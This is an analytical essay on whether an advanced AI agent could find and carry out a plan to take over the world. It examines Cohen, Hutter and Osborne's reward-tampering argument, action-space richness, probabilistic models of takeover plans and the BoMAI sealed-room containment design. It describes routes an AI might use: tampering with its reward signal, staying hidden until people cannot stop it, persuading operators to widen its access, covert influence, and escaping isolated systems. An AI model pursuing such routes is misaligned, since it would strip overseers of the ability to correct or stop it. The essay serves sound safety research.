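# Would an advanced AI agent find a way to take over the world?

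## What exactly is the claim, and who makes it?

Some arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe include the claim that a system with a wide enough range of possible actions has some route to decisive power over people, and that a good enough planner would find that route and follow it to the end. This claim is about what an AI system would be able to do, while the better-known worry is that it might have the wrong goals. The two are separate because a system with terrible goals could lack the means to act on them, and a system able to take control of the world could have no reason to do so.

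The idea is older than today's AI systems. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, names Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as prominent researchers from the same era. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a position so strong that nobody could stop an AI from pursuing its goals. He also listed abilities that would help an AI reach that position, which, according to the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*, include improving its own intelligence, strategising against opposition and manipulating people. The claim still has forceful defenders. *The Problem* predicts human extinction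 if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) sets out its argument as six numbered assumptions. This is probably the easiest version to examine, because a reader can see how each assumption supports the conclusion.

### An agent that books a table

Suppose a family asks a software assistant to book a restaurant table. The assistant is an *agent*, a system that observes its surroundings and picks actions to reach a goal. It observes web pages and incoming emails, and it acts by pressing buttons and sending messages. Its *action space* is the set of all actions it can take. If it can only press "book" or "cancel" on one restaurant's website, its action space contains two actions. If it can write emails, its action space contains every possible email.

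A *policy* is a rule that picks an action after each possible history of observations, such as "ask the nearest restaurant first, and if it is full, ask the next". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) formalizes this with finite sets of observations and actions. A history is an alternating sequence of the two, and a goal is a preference between policies based on the histories they tend to produce. A *plan* is more concrete than a policy. It is a sequence of actions, possibly with branches for what may happen.

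The assistant is a *planner* if it compares the predicted results of possible plans before it acts. It might predict that the nearest restaurant will be full on a Saturday, and write to a quieter one instead. It makes that prediction with its *world model*, which is what it has learned about the results of its actions. *Search* is any procedure that generates and compares candidate plans, whether by working through a list or by learned judgement. Many researchers believe that AI needs an internal picture of its surroundings to match people at long tasks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) points to growing evidence that even agents without an explicit world model learn an implicit one.

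*Takeover* means gaining enough control over infrastructure and resources that people can no longer stop or correct the agent. Cohen reaches much the same definition in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, a follow-up essay he wrote for a prize competition, by asking what an AI would need in order to kill everyone. It would have to withstand our attempts to shut it off once we noticed something was wrong, including attempts with conventional weapons, and he thinks this requires control of strategically important infrastructure.

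### The 2022 argument

The paper is mainly about reinforcement learning, in which an AI program receives a numerical reward and learns to act to get more of it. Hutter had earlier defined such an agent in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. In each cycle, the agent acts on its environment and perceives an observation and a reward, and its task is to maximise the sum of future rewards. Hutter gives a formula for the best actions when the agent knows how likely each response from its environment is. A chess program is nearly in this situation, because its programmers give it the rules. But nobody has a program for the real world, as Cohen says in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, so an agent acting there must learn how its actions lead to rewards.

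His illustration is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is whatever number the camera sees. Two hypotheses fit all the agent's past rewards equally well: the reward equals the number on the box, or the reward equals the number in front of the camera. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, and from then on the agent will try to raise the number the camera sees and ignore the state of the world.

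Six assumptions lead from here to catastrophe. In paraphrase:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands what learning costs and what it is worth, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. Such an agent probably has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal (the camera's number) and not the thing that we meant the signal to stand for.
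4. An experiment to tell the two hypotheses apart costs the agent little.
5. If we cannot conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, it is "probably possible for an agent with a rich enough action space".
6. In a game that can be won, a sufficiently advanced agent will probably be able to beat a suboptimal one.

Assumptions 1 to 4 give the agent a motive. An agent that has settled on the camera's number as its goal does best, by its own measure, if the camera sees a 1 for ever. Small-scale cheating would fail because people would notice and switch the agent off. The agent would also always have a reason to do more. In the interview, Cohen supposes that extra effort could cut the risk of losing full reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, and he expects the agent to make that effort. It might build defences against comets,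 for example. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, he and Hutter describe the result as a competition with people for every joule of usable energy on Earth.

Those four assumptions imply that takeover would serve the agent, but not that the agent could win such a competition. Assumption 5 lets the argument conclude that some policy open to the agent achieves takeover, and Assumption 6 that the agent prevails, although people will try to stop it. The game here is the contest for energy and infrastructure, and humans are the suboptimal player.

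Cohen's case that suitable policies exist depends on who bears the burden of proof. To say that an extremely advanced agent has no way to do something is to rule out every option in a vast set, so he thinks anyone who says this has to support it for the particular setting. In the essay, he applies this reasoning to Assumption 4, which concerns whether the agent can run an experiment without giving up much, and refers back to the paper's section "Existence of Policies". The argument concerns "rich" domains, which are roughly those too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies or prove that a given result is out of reach. People disagree about whether our failure to prove something impossible makes it probable.

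The argument has an unnumbered step between Assumptions 5 and 6. When Cohen goes through the list on Hear This Idea, he adds after Assumption 5 that if schemes for takeover exist, an agent this capable will probably find them. This doesn't follow from Assumption 1, which concerns hypotheses about how the environment works. For those hypotheses, Cohen reasons in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* that if people can work out some possible explanations of where reward comes from, a very advanced agent should notice them too. People have already thought of the camera, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has worked out a reliable plan for taking over the world, so the same reasoning does not apply to takeover plans. Assumption 6 could include the missing step, since a player who wins must have found a winning line of play. It would then cover both finding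 a plan and succeeding against resistance, which are quite different achievements.

At least one commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the essay accepts that advanced agents may tamper with their rewards but cannot see how the catastrophe follows from the six assumptions alone. Other commenters dispute how much weight to give the paper's peer review, which Cohen offers as a sign that the argument is valid. Even if the argument is valid, it supports its conclusion only to the extent that its premises are credible.

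### Four claims in one

The argument can be restated as four claims that need different evidence: a plan for taking over the world exists, the agent would find it by searching, it would work against opponents, and the agent would choose it.

The existence claim is that some plan available to the agent would end in takeover, given how the rest of the world would actually respond. The claim can be true even if nobody knows which plan that is. The best evidence for it would be a plan that specialists in the relevant fields had examined and could not fault. Weaker support would come from cases in which a small group with little initial power gained control of a much larger system. The evidence against it would be a demonstration that nothing the agent can do would affect enough of the world to take it over. Cohen himself believes this can be shown for one of his own designs, in which a physical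 barrier encloses both the AI and its human operator for the length of each task.

The search claim is that the agent, using its own search procedure and the knowledge and computing time it has, would find a plan for taking over the world. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) calls this "takeover-inclusive search" and lists it as a prerequisite of a deliberate takeover. Carlsmith notes that an AI system could know the world well enough to recognise a path to power, yet still leave takeover plans out of its search. The relevant evidence comes from problems in which good answers are rare, many steps are needed and partial success earns nothing. The claim would be stronger if programs regularly found strategies in such problems that their designers had missed, but weaker if they did so only where they could practise millions of times in an exact simulation.

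A plan that looks good in the agent's world model may also fail because people, or other AI systems, notice it and respond. This overlaps with the existence claim, because a plan that defenders would certainly defeat is not a winning plan. But a winning plan exists if it would in fact work, whereas the agent has to choose one beforehand, using an imperfect model of people who may be trying to mislead it. Contests against defenders who adapt, in settings where the agent could not practise, would be good evidence either way. The human record suggests that taking over the world is hard. When an interviewer on Hear This Idea said that large groups of people had tried and failed, Cohen agreed that it was very hard.

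The last claim is that the agent would choose the takeover plan over everything else it could do. Assumptions 1 to 4 give one account of why a reward maximiser with a long time horizon would do so. Turner (2022), *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, offers another, with theorems on when optimal policies tend to seek power, though Turner cautions that learned policies are rarely optimal. An agent that could take over might still not choose to. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that a system can tend to bring about some outcome in many circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. A comment on Carlsmith's essay similarly notes that takeover could be possible, and even easy, without being rational. The relevant evidence is what trained systems do when they have a real opportunity, or one they believe is real.

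The probabilities of these claims multiply, so someone who gives each one 80 per cent, given the ones before it, ends up at about 41 per cent for a single agent. The claims also affect one another. Carlsmith thinks that the classic argument, which he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, depends very heavily on the premise that some AIs will be able to take over "very easily" and by many different methods. If that is true, an AI has little to lose by trying, and if it objects to one method it can use another. If takeover is merely possible, the AI has to consider what happens if the attempt fails. It is also more plausible that training could make the AI reject every method when there are only a few. A low probability for existence or search therefore lowers the probability of the choice as well.

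### Cohen's numbers

In the follow-up essay, Cohen makes more modest claims about AI capability than the paper's conclusion might suggest. He writes that taking over the world "appears to be hard", and he does not expect merely human-level AI to present an existential risk, except by helping people build something more advanced. He declines to comment on "merely Einstein-level agents" and sets no limit on how long it might take to get from human-level AI to a dangerous one.

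He then assigns probabilities, all of them deliberately tilted towards survival. He gives 15 per cent to the possibility that Assumption 5 fails for at least a tenth of the relevant agents, and 5 per cent to the possibility that Assumption 6 fails for at least one in a hundred of them. The relevant agents are extremely advanced ones whose developers make no attempt to avoid the six assumptions. These figures feed into a 10 per cent chance that every such agent breaks at least one assumption. Cohen adds four other ways to survive:

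| Route to survival | Cohen's optimistic probability |
|---|---|
| Governments pass and enforce laws against such agents | 20% |
| A group stops everyone else with weapons, spyware or lesser AI | 15% |
| A group stops everyone else with a very advanced AI of a safer design | 13% |
| Fewer than ten careless developers ever run such agents | 3% |
| Every such agent breaks at least one assumption | 10% |

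The total is 61 per cent, which leaves at least 39 per cent for catastrophe. He adds up the routes as though no two could occur together, which also pushes the estimate towards survival.

Cohen's 15 per cent mostly reflects a guess about whether developers would contain their agents, rather than the chance that no takeover plan exists. His explanation of the figure is almost entirely about containment. The one case he describes in which Assumption 5 fails is his own sealed-box design, and he discusses how many developers would bother with it when it would be "a bit of an ordeal to set up properly". He gives no separate figure for the chance that an agent with open access to the world would be unable to take over.

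### What "sufficiently advanced" means

The 5 per cent for Assumption 6 is odd for a different reason. Cohen explains in the essay that by "sufficiently advanced" AI he means AI that is "capable enough to take over the world if it wanted to". This definition makes much of the argument true by stipulation. An agent that is able to take over has a takeover plan available to it, can find that plan and can carry it out against resistance, so the only open question is whether it would choose to. The definition doesn't show whether anyone can build such an agent.

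Cohen replies that Assumption 6 amounts to the statement that "dangerous AI", as he has defined it, is a coherent concept. He says a reader who finds the concept coherent but thinks we will never build such a thing should instead adjust the 3 per cent for the possibility that fewer than ten careless developers ever run such agents. This answer is logically fair, but it leaves the most interesting question about capability in a small part of the calculation. The 3 per cent has to cover both the chance that AI stalls somewhere above human level and never becomes able to take over, and the chance that nearly everybody who could run such a system is careful.

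His second reply is that he seriously doubts that very advanced agents would have any difficulty outwitting us in a contest for resources and infrastructure. This is a claim about the world only if "very advanced" means something other than "able to take over". If it means "better than the best human experts at planning, persuasion and programming", as measured by tests unrelated to takeover, then Assumption 6 is no longer true by definition. It becomes a prediction, which may well be true, that an agent with those skills would defeat the combined efforts of governments, companies and armies.

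Other formal work also assumes that the agent is capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a "very capable agent" as one whose policy maximises a proxy reward (a stand-in for what people want) given knowledge of how its environment turns policies into outcomes. This assumption is reasonable for studying what goes wrong with badly specified objectives, since it rules out the agent's mistakes as a cause. But a result that assumes so much knowledge can't be evidence that an agent with that knowledge is possible.

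The definition does not settle whether anyone can build an agent that meets it. An interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested to Cohen that "sufficiently advanced" might mean so advanced that we are unlikely to build such agents soon. Cohen thought it extremely unlikely that building them would be that hard, though he said it could plausibly take another 80 years. He gave no argument for either judgement in that exchange, and the six assumptions do not contain one.

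## When is an action space rich enough, and when is it too poor?

Assumption 5 covers only agents with "a rich enough action space". An assistant that can press two buttons on a restaurant's website presumably doesn't have one, but an assistant that can email anybody in the world might. The phrase is too vague to classify the agents in between. The number of actions isn't a reliable measure, because some enormous action spaces give an agent almost no influence and some tiny ones give it a lot.

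### What makes a domain rich

Writers on AI safety were calling domains "rich" before Cohen, Hutter and Osborne used the word for action spaces. The full definition calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that two conditions hold:

1. Its possible strategies are too numerous and irregular for us to search for all the best ones.
2. Its known rules do not easily let us prove that some event cannot happen, or that some goal is out of reach.

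As a mathematical game, tic-tac-toe meets neither condition. The players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer can check every game and prove that careful play by both sides ends in a draw. Chess meets the first condition because nobody has found perfect play, but its rules still let us prove some outcomes impossible. For example, a player with only a king and a bishop cannot checkmate a lone king, however intelligent that player is.

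One ranking of action spaces, from poorest to richest, starts with tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as mathematical games, followed by tic-tac-toe in the real world, the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole. Mathematical Go ranks below real-world tic-tac-toe, even though Go has vastly more positions, because the players in real-world tic-tac-toe are people, who can get tired or take a bribe, and the rules of the game don't limit that.

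*Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an unfinished article on the explanatory website Arbital, lists ways to win a real-world game of chess. A player could choose a move that is likely to fool this particular opponent. They could also annoy the opponent, offer candy or future wins in return for losing, drug or shoot them, move pieces while nobody is looking, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. In one of the more far-fetched examples, the player uses badly designed circuits as a radio, connects to a wireless network, and builds a smarter agent online. The last option is to get whatever the player wanted from winning in an entirely different way.

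Most of these options require the ability to act physically, spend money or communicate with people. A chess program that can only output legal moves can take the first option on the list, and perhaps the second. The list is good evidence that chess in the real world is a rich domain, but an agent in a rich domain can still have very few actions available to it.

According to the entry, we should give at least a one-in-three probability that a superintelligence is "cognitively uncontainable" if its options are more complicated than those of a machine that only answers questions about what standard set theory can prove. Roughly, this means that we cannot think of all the strategies it might use. This claim is about our ability to predict the system, and it is much weaker than a claim about takeover. For example, a chess grandmaster can surprise a beginner on every move without having any power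 outside the game.

Assumption 5 goes further, concluding from the lack of any conceivable disproof that an achievement is "probably possible". The second condition for richness makes this step look weak. Suppose somebody starts with a 50 per cent probability that a certain agent could take over, then looks for a proof that it couldn't and finds none. In a rich domain, they would probably have found no proof even if takeover were impossible. If the chance of finding none in that case is 99 per cent, their probability that takeover is possible should rise only to about 50.3 per cent. A high probability requires other evidence, such as a record of capable planners reaching goals that other people thought unreachable.

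Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, draw a more careful conclusion from the same gap in our knowledge. They point out that researchers have described ways we could irreversibly lose control of AI agents, and that nobody has shown these to be impossible. They say the likelihood is very hard to establish, but argue for precaution because the harm would be so severe. Their argument doesn't depend on Assumption 5, only on a probability of losing control that we can't dismiss.

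### Counting outcomes instead of actions

Language models write in tokens, which are words and word fragments. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write 50,000^1,000 different messages of 1,000 tokens, or about 10^4,699. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

If the system were in a sealed room and every message were burned unread, none of its 10^4,699 actions would affect anything outside the room. The action space would be as large as before, but every action would lead to the same outcome.

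Two actions can be enough if they can affect the world. An agent that can only press a telegraph key or leave it alone can send any of those thousand-token messages in about 15,600 steps, because each token carries 15.6 bits and each step sends one. If someone at the far end reads the messages and acts on them, this agent has far more influence than the one in the sealed room.

Bengio and colleagues use the word *affordances* for the extent of an AI's possible actions, and therefore its capacity to bring about the outcomes it wants. Their example of an agent with no affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot act on the world however intelligent they are. This is true only when the paralysis is complete. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could still blink one eye, and he dictated a book by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the right letter.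 He had very few possible actions, and his capacity to bring about outcomes came mostly from the assistant.

Bauby's assistant wanted to help, but a person who intends to refuse may also widen an agent's reach. Cohen's *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* recounts an early attempt to test this. In a 2002 role-play, Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI that could only talk, and tried to persuade people playing its operator to connect it to channels where it could do more. All three had believed that nothing he said could sway them, but two gave in. Three people is a tiny sample, and giving in has no real consequences in a role-play, so this is weak evidence about how often a real operator would yield. Still, it is enough to show that we can't assume a text channel to one person gives an agent no way to extend its reach.

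An agent can also influence something physically without being able to control it. In Arbital's example, a pebble thrown on Earth has some gravitational effect on the Moon. We don't think any thrower could use this effect to achieve anything, because nobody could isolate a part of it to steer. So even though everything in the real world interacts with everything else, an agent may still have few outcomes to choose from.

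The same distinction explains why removing actions may achieve little. Suppose a filter blocks all but one in every 10^1,000 of the possible messages. About 10^3,699 remain, and they may include a version of every message that mattered. Cohen makes a similar argument about proposals to restrict a chatbot to truthful statements. If it learns what counts as true from human judgements, it can still say anything that a person would judge to be true, and other statements would be little use for persuading people anyway. He thinks a stricter filter would reduce the outcomes the chatbot could reach. If it could make a statement only when that statement was true under every plausible interpretation of "true", it could probably say only the most obvious and familiar things, and it would lose most of its usefulness.

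Some researchers prefer to regulate actions because outcomes are harder to count. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that states of the world are hard to define or observe in open-ended settings, whereas developers know the action space in advance and agents can observe their own actions. On this view, a combination of a few actions may still be low-risk, but we cannot be certain that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions is, so regulators should prohibit such sequences. Limiting length is reasonable when we know nothing else about an agent, but length is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular agent is. A chess engine can make a million moves without affecting anything outside the game, and one command can delete a company's database.

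There is one simple mathematical fact in favour of larger action spaces. Let V(A) be the highest probability of takeover that any policy can achieve with the action space A. If a second action space B contains everything in A and more, then V(B) is at least as high as V(A), because an agent with the larger set can ignore the extra actions and follow the policy that was best before. Adding actions therefore never lowers the best achievable value. (This supposes that the rest of the world behaves as it did before. In practice, people may watch an agent more closely once they know that it can move money.)

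But we can't tell from the inequality where V becomes large, or whether it ever does, since the inequality would hold even if V stayed close to zero for every action space anybody could build. Adding a million new typefaces for the messages in the sealed room would leave V at zero, while adding a single telephone line might raise it a great deal. The inequality also concerns the best policy that exists, and a larger set of actions may make that policy harder to find.

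### A million small chances

Many people feel that if an agent has a vast number of options, at least one is likely to work, even if each looks hopeless. A simple model shows how this could be true. Suppose an agent has a million possible plans for takeover, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of working. The probability that they all fail is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent. So there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one plan would work, although an expert who examined any single plan would be right to dismiss it.

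Now suppose that all of the plans also depend on the same condition, such as nobody noticing the attempt until it is too late to stop, and that this condition has a 1 per cent chance of holding. The chance that at least one plan works is now 1 per cent of 63 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent. Adding plans barely helps, because the chance can never exceed 1 per cent.

| Model | Chance that at least one plan works |
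|---|---|
| 1 million independent plans | 63% |
| 10 million independent plans | over 99.99% |
| 1 million plans that share one 1% condition | 0.6% |
| 10 million plans that share one 1% condition | just under 1% |
| 10 groups of plans, each with its own 1% condition | up to 10% |
| 100 groups of plans, each with its own 1% condition | up to 63% |

The last two rows assume that the groups are independent, and that a group almost certainly contains a working plan if its condition holds. They show that the number of plans matters much less than the number of separate conditions the plans depend on. For example, a billion ways to phrase the same persuasive email are close to being one plan, because they depend on nearly the same conditions.

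Cohen applies this kind of reasoning to safety measures. In AI debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, he worries that one of them might trick the judge into running dangerous code. He would much prefer a method with a 20 per cent chance of being safe every time anyone uses it to one with an independent 80 per cent chance of being safe on each use. After eight uses, the chance that the second method has been safe throughout is below 17 per cent. Repeated use is therefore a problem for a safety measure whose failures are independent. Having many possible takeover plans helps an agent less if the plans would fail for the same reason.

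The shared-condition model probably fits takeover better. Cohen's own account contains conditions that seem to apply to every plan. He writes in the follow-up essay that gaining a huge amount of power presumably requires going unnoticed for a while. In discussing whether an off-switch would help, he says that an agent's scheme must stay undetectable until people are powerless to stop it. Whatever plan the agent chose, it would also face the same armies and the same shortage of robots, and it would have the same weaknesses. If it is bad at predicting how people respond to a crisis, that will spoil many plans at once.

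People who think takeover would be easy can accept all of this but dispute the 1 per cent figure. If a very advanced agent had a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden, the shared condition would cap the total probability at 90 per cent, which offers little reassurance.

They can also argue that an apparent bottleneck has ways around it. An AI without robots seems unable to run the physical infrastructure it depends on, but Bengio and colleagues reply that it could still increase its power by paying people, covertly influencing leaders and public opinion, or hacking critical infrastructure. They also note that a planner doesn't have to find the best plan, since several will be "good enough". If each obstacle has several independent ways around it, the result moves back towards the independent model. But a way around one obstacle may add a new condition that many plans share. For example, every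 plan that relies on hired workers needs them to keep working once they suspect who is paying them.

### An agent in a sealed room

One approach to making a safe question-answering AI, according to Arbital, is to constrain its options so drastically that its domain becomes narrow even from the system's own perspective. The hard part is knowing that this has worked. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) attempt it in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* with Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), the sealed-box design that Cohen offers as his exception to Assumption 5.

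BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen. The operator types a reply and gives BoMAI a reward between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door before the last step, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. A new episode begins only when an operator comes back and the door locks again.

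The agent is "myopic", meaning that it chooses its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. Nothing it prints can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the operator has given out all the rewards for that episode. Outside effects, such as seizing the world's power stations, therefore cannot increase the reward it is maximising. Yet its action space is every text up to some length, which could easily include our 10^4,699 messages.

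Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a problem with this. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, and somebody could alter that memory later. Two hypotheses then fit the agent's past experience, as with the magic box and the camera: its reward is the number the operator gives, or it is the number the memory ends up containing. An agent that acted on the second would have a reason to trick the operator into starting some process outside that would later change the number in memory.

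To address this, BoMAI favours world models that need little memory during an episode. Each candidate model is a program with limited working space during an episode and unlimited space between episodes. A model can save space by treating the outside world as frozen during an episode and computing what happened there afterwards. If the current reward in a model depends on outside events, the model has to track those events during the episode, which takes more space. BoMAI multiplies a model's initial probability by β, a number between 0 and 1, for every unit of space the model uses during an episode. With β at 0.01, a model that needs ten extra units starts out 10^20 times less probable than an otherwise similar one.

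Cohen and colleagues call a world model *benign* if the reward it models does not depend on outside events that the current episode's actions have caused. They prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches one as β approaches zero. They also prove that, in the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. BoMAI sometimes lets this mentor choose its actions for an episode, and does so less often as it has less to learn.

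The safety theorem depends on some large assumptions. The true environment has to be among the world models that BoMAI considers, so BoMAI must in effect simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues call the design "wildly intractable" for this reason. The room has to keep information in, and nobody can have tampered with the computer. The most distinctive premise is the Space Requirements Assumption, that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more space than a true model of the environment. The theorem also covers only BoMAI's eventual behavior. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that opening the door stops the rewards well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

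They also looked for evidence that larger environments take more memory to model. For each of ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, they found the smallest neural network that scored above the median. They compared the width of the network's widest hidden layer, as a stand-in for memory, with the number of variables describing the task. The widths ranged from 8 for a pendulum with 3 variables to 1,600 for a two-legged walker with 24. But an easier version of the walker also had 24 variables and needed a width of only 400, so the difficulty of the task matters too.

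This is far from a test of the Space Requirements Assumption, because the tasks are different environments of different sizes, whereas the assumption concerns one environment with and without an extra part. Cohen and colleagues name that comparison as the next step and say they found no existing data on it. They present the experiment mainly as a sign that the assumption is testable.

Other researchers have looked for flaws in the proof. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post about the design, Cohen awarded prizes for useful comments. Wei Dai won the largest, $120, for an objection about simulated aliens. A short program might describe an entire universe whose inhabitants predict BoMAI's observations accurately, and they might use those predictions to steer what it does. A defender can answer that the Space Requirements Assumption already excludes this model if the aliens steer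 BoMAI for the sake of effects outside the room, because the model's rewards would then depend on outside events. With that answer, the proof relies even more on the assumption.

BoMAI can affect the outside world even if the proof is sound, because the operator eventually leaves the room and may act on what they read on the screen. The room prevents a takeover during the episode, and the agent has no incentive to bring one about afterward. If the operator waited a week and based the reward on how well the advice had turned out, the agent would have an incentive to influence events outside the room, even though the room and the action space would be the same. So BoMAI is only partly an example of an action space that is too poor, because its safety also depends on when the rewards arrive.

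Cohen and colleagues also consider whether BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening to damage the outside world unless it gets a high reward. They argue that it could do such damage only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing. This seems right if the operator recognises the threat, but it is less reassuring if the operator leaves with a bad idea that they believe is their own.

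The proposed room shows how much work it takes to rule things out in the physical world. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a metal screen to block radio waves. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If pressure sensors detect a leak into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues put the risk to the operator well below that of a coal miner or an astronaut. They also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, and dismiss the idea because a person's body stops about one every few years.

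They think a large company could afford to build this, but Cohen writes in the follow-up essay that he does not expect physical containment to be common unless regulation requires it. Myopia also has a drawback, since he thinks many people and organisations will want agents that plan over the long term.

### What agents can reach in 2026

Developers in 2026 commonly let agents browse the web, run commands on a computer, edit code and send messages, sometimes for hours without anybody approving each step. This is nearly the opposite of BoMAI's access. Much of what these agents produce is still text, but a command typed into a live computer takes effect at once, and the agent sees the result and can adjust its next action. BoMAI's text has to pass through a person in a glass box, and its effects outside the box come too late to increase its reward.

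Bengio and colleagues think that even an AI confined to an isolated computer can act on the world to some extent by influencing its operators, and that internet access greatly widens what it can do. They argue that being limited to the internet is not a severe restriction, pointing to what human hackers have achieved and to how the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. But a chief executive who works from home has staff who recognise their authority, a bank that honours their signature and a legal right to give orders. An AI agent with the same internet connection has these only if somebody grants them or it obtains them by deception.

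An agent can also reach more than its developers intend. If an isolated computer has a flaw that lets the agent out, the agent's action space includes the systems it can reach from there. Some agents have already acted on systems that their developers never meant them to touch. The BoMAI proof works because the designers can list every way information might leave the room. Nobody can write such a list for an agent on the open internet, so its domain is rich by both conditions, even if all its routes to takeover happened to fail.

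## Is there a takeover plan to be found?

An agent on the open internet is in a rich domain, so nobody can prove that it has no route to takeover. Assumption 5 is supposed to let us infer from this lack of proof that a route probably exists. It applies to achievements that we "cannot conceivably find" a theoretical argument against, and that phrase can be read strictly or loosely.

On a strict reading, the words cover only achievements that no argument could ever rule out, however good our theories became. If some agent really couldn't take over, a complete enough description of the agent, the world and its defenders would presumably imply this, and that would be a theoretical argument. So nobody can tell whether takeover meets the strict condition without already knowing whether takeover is possible. On a loose reading, the words mean that we have looked for an argument against takeover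 and can't imagine where one would come from. We can check that, but it is mostly a fact about the state of our theories, and an agent could still be unable to take over for reasons too messy for any theory to capture.

The loose reading would have given the wrong answer to an old problem in geometry. The ancient Greeks wanted a way to divide any angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. For about two thousand years, nobody found a method or proved that none existed. A mathematician in 1800 who concluded that a method probably existed would have been wrong. *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?* (2009) recounts how Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no method using only these tools works for every angle.

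The rest of the story is more favourable to Cohen, because the problem becomes solvable with two marks on the straight edge. Wantzel's proof is still correct, but it only covers a fixed set of tools. Cohen and colleagues could prove something about BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, because they had fixed its tools in advance. A similar proof for an agent on the internet would probably leave out a tool. This is a good reason to distrust apparent proofs that an agent couldn't take over, but it doesn't make takeover probable.

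### Who has to prove what

Cohen's main defence is that anyone who rules out every option in a vast set bears the burden of proof. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he applies this to the agent's experiments on its reward, and doubts that human operators will have the "power and brilliance" to block every experiment the agent could easily run.

The vast number of possible experiments is a convincing reason to expect that at least one would work. The agent in the magic-box example needs only a piece of paper and a camera, and people can easily think of other experiments, many of which need nobody's help. The number of possible takeover plans is also vast, but it is a weaker reason to expect that one would work, because every plan needs a long run of successes, most of them at the expense of people who would object.

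The burden-of-proof argument works against someone who claims that no takeover plan exists, because that claim takes a lot to prove. It doesn't support the claim that a plan probably exists, which needs its own evidence.

A better argument for plans that nobody has thought of comes from the philosophy of science. Suppose a security expert lists every route to takeover they can imagine, finds a fatal flaw in each, and concludes that there is no route. This reasoning by elimination works only if the list is complete. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists' lists of possible theories have often left out reasonable alternatives to the ones they accepted (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023, *Conceiving the Inconceivable*). Each time scientists later accepted a new theory, they learned that their predecessors had missed at least one alternative. Stanford infers that today's scientists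 are probably missing some as well.

The expert's list is surely incomplete too, and a more capable planner would think of plans that aren't on it. If every theory on a scientist's list is false, the true one must be missing from the list, because something must be true of the world. But there may be no takeover plan that works, so if every plan on the expert's list fails, the missing plans may all fail too.

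### Possible from here, against resistance

"Possible" can mean several things, and arguments about AI often shift from one meaning to another. AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer readers' questions, gives the example of travelling faster than light, which is logically possible but physically impossible. Far more is physically possible than any particular person or machine can do.

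Physics may allow a world in which an AI controls the power stations and chip factories, but an agent that starts with a rented server and faces people who want to stop it may have no way to get there. Similarly, two chess players who cooperated could reach a position with nine white queens against a lone black king, but White can't force it from the opening position against a competent opponent.

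The physicist David Deutsch has defended a principle that looks like a philosophical precursor to Assumption 5. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that anything the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. Ally's Newsletter quotes a blunter version, in which achieving such things is "just a matter of ingenuity". Deutsch's argument is roughly that if physics permitted some change to the world, but nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew, this would be a regularity in nature. It would need an explanation, which would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so physics would forbid the change after all.

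Even if Deutsch is right, we can't infer from his principle what one agent can do from a given starting point. The principle places no limit on how long it takes to gain the right knowledge, or on who gains it first. It also applies equally to defence. Physics doesn't appear to forbid a world in which people build very capable AI and keep control of it, so by the same principle that is achievable too. Deutsch draws similar optimistic conclusions, and holds that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge.

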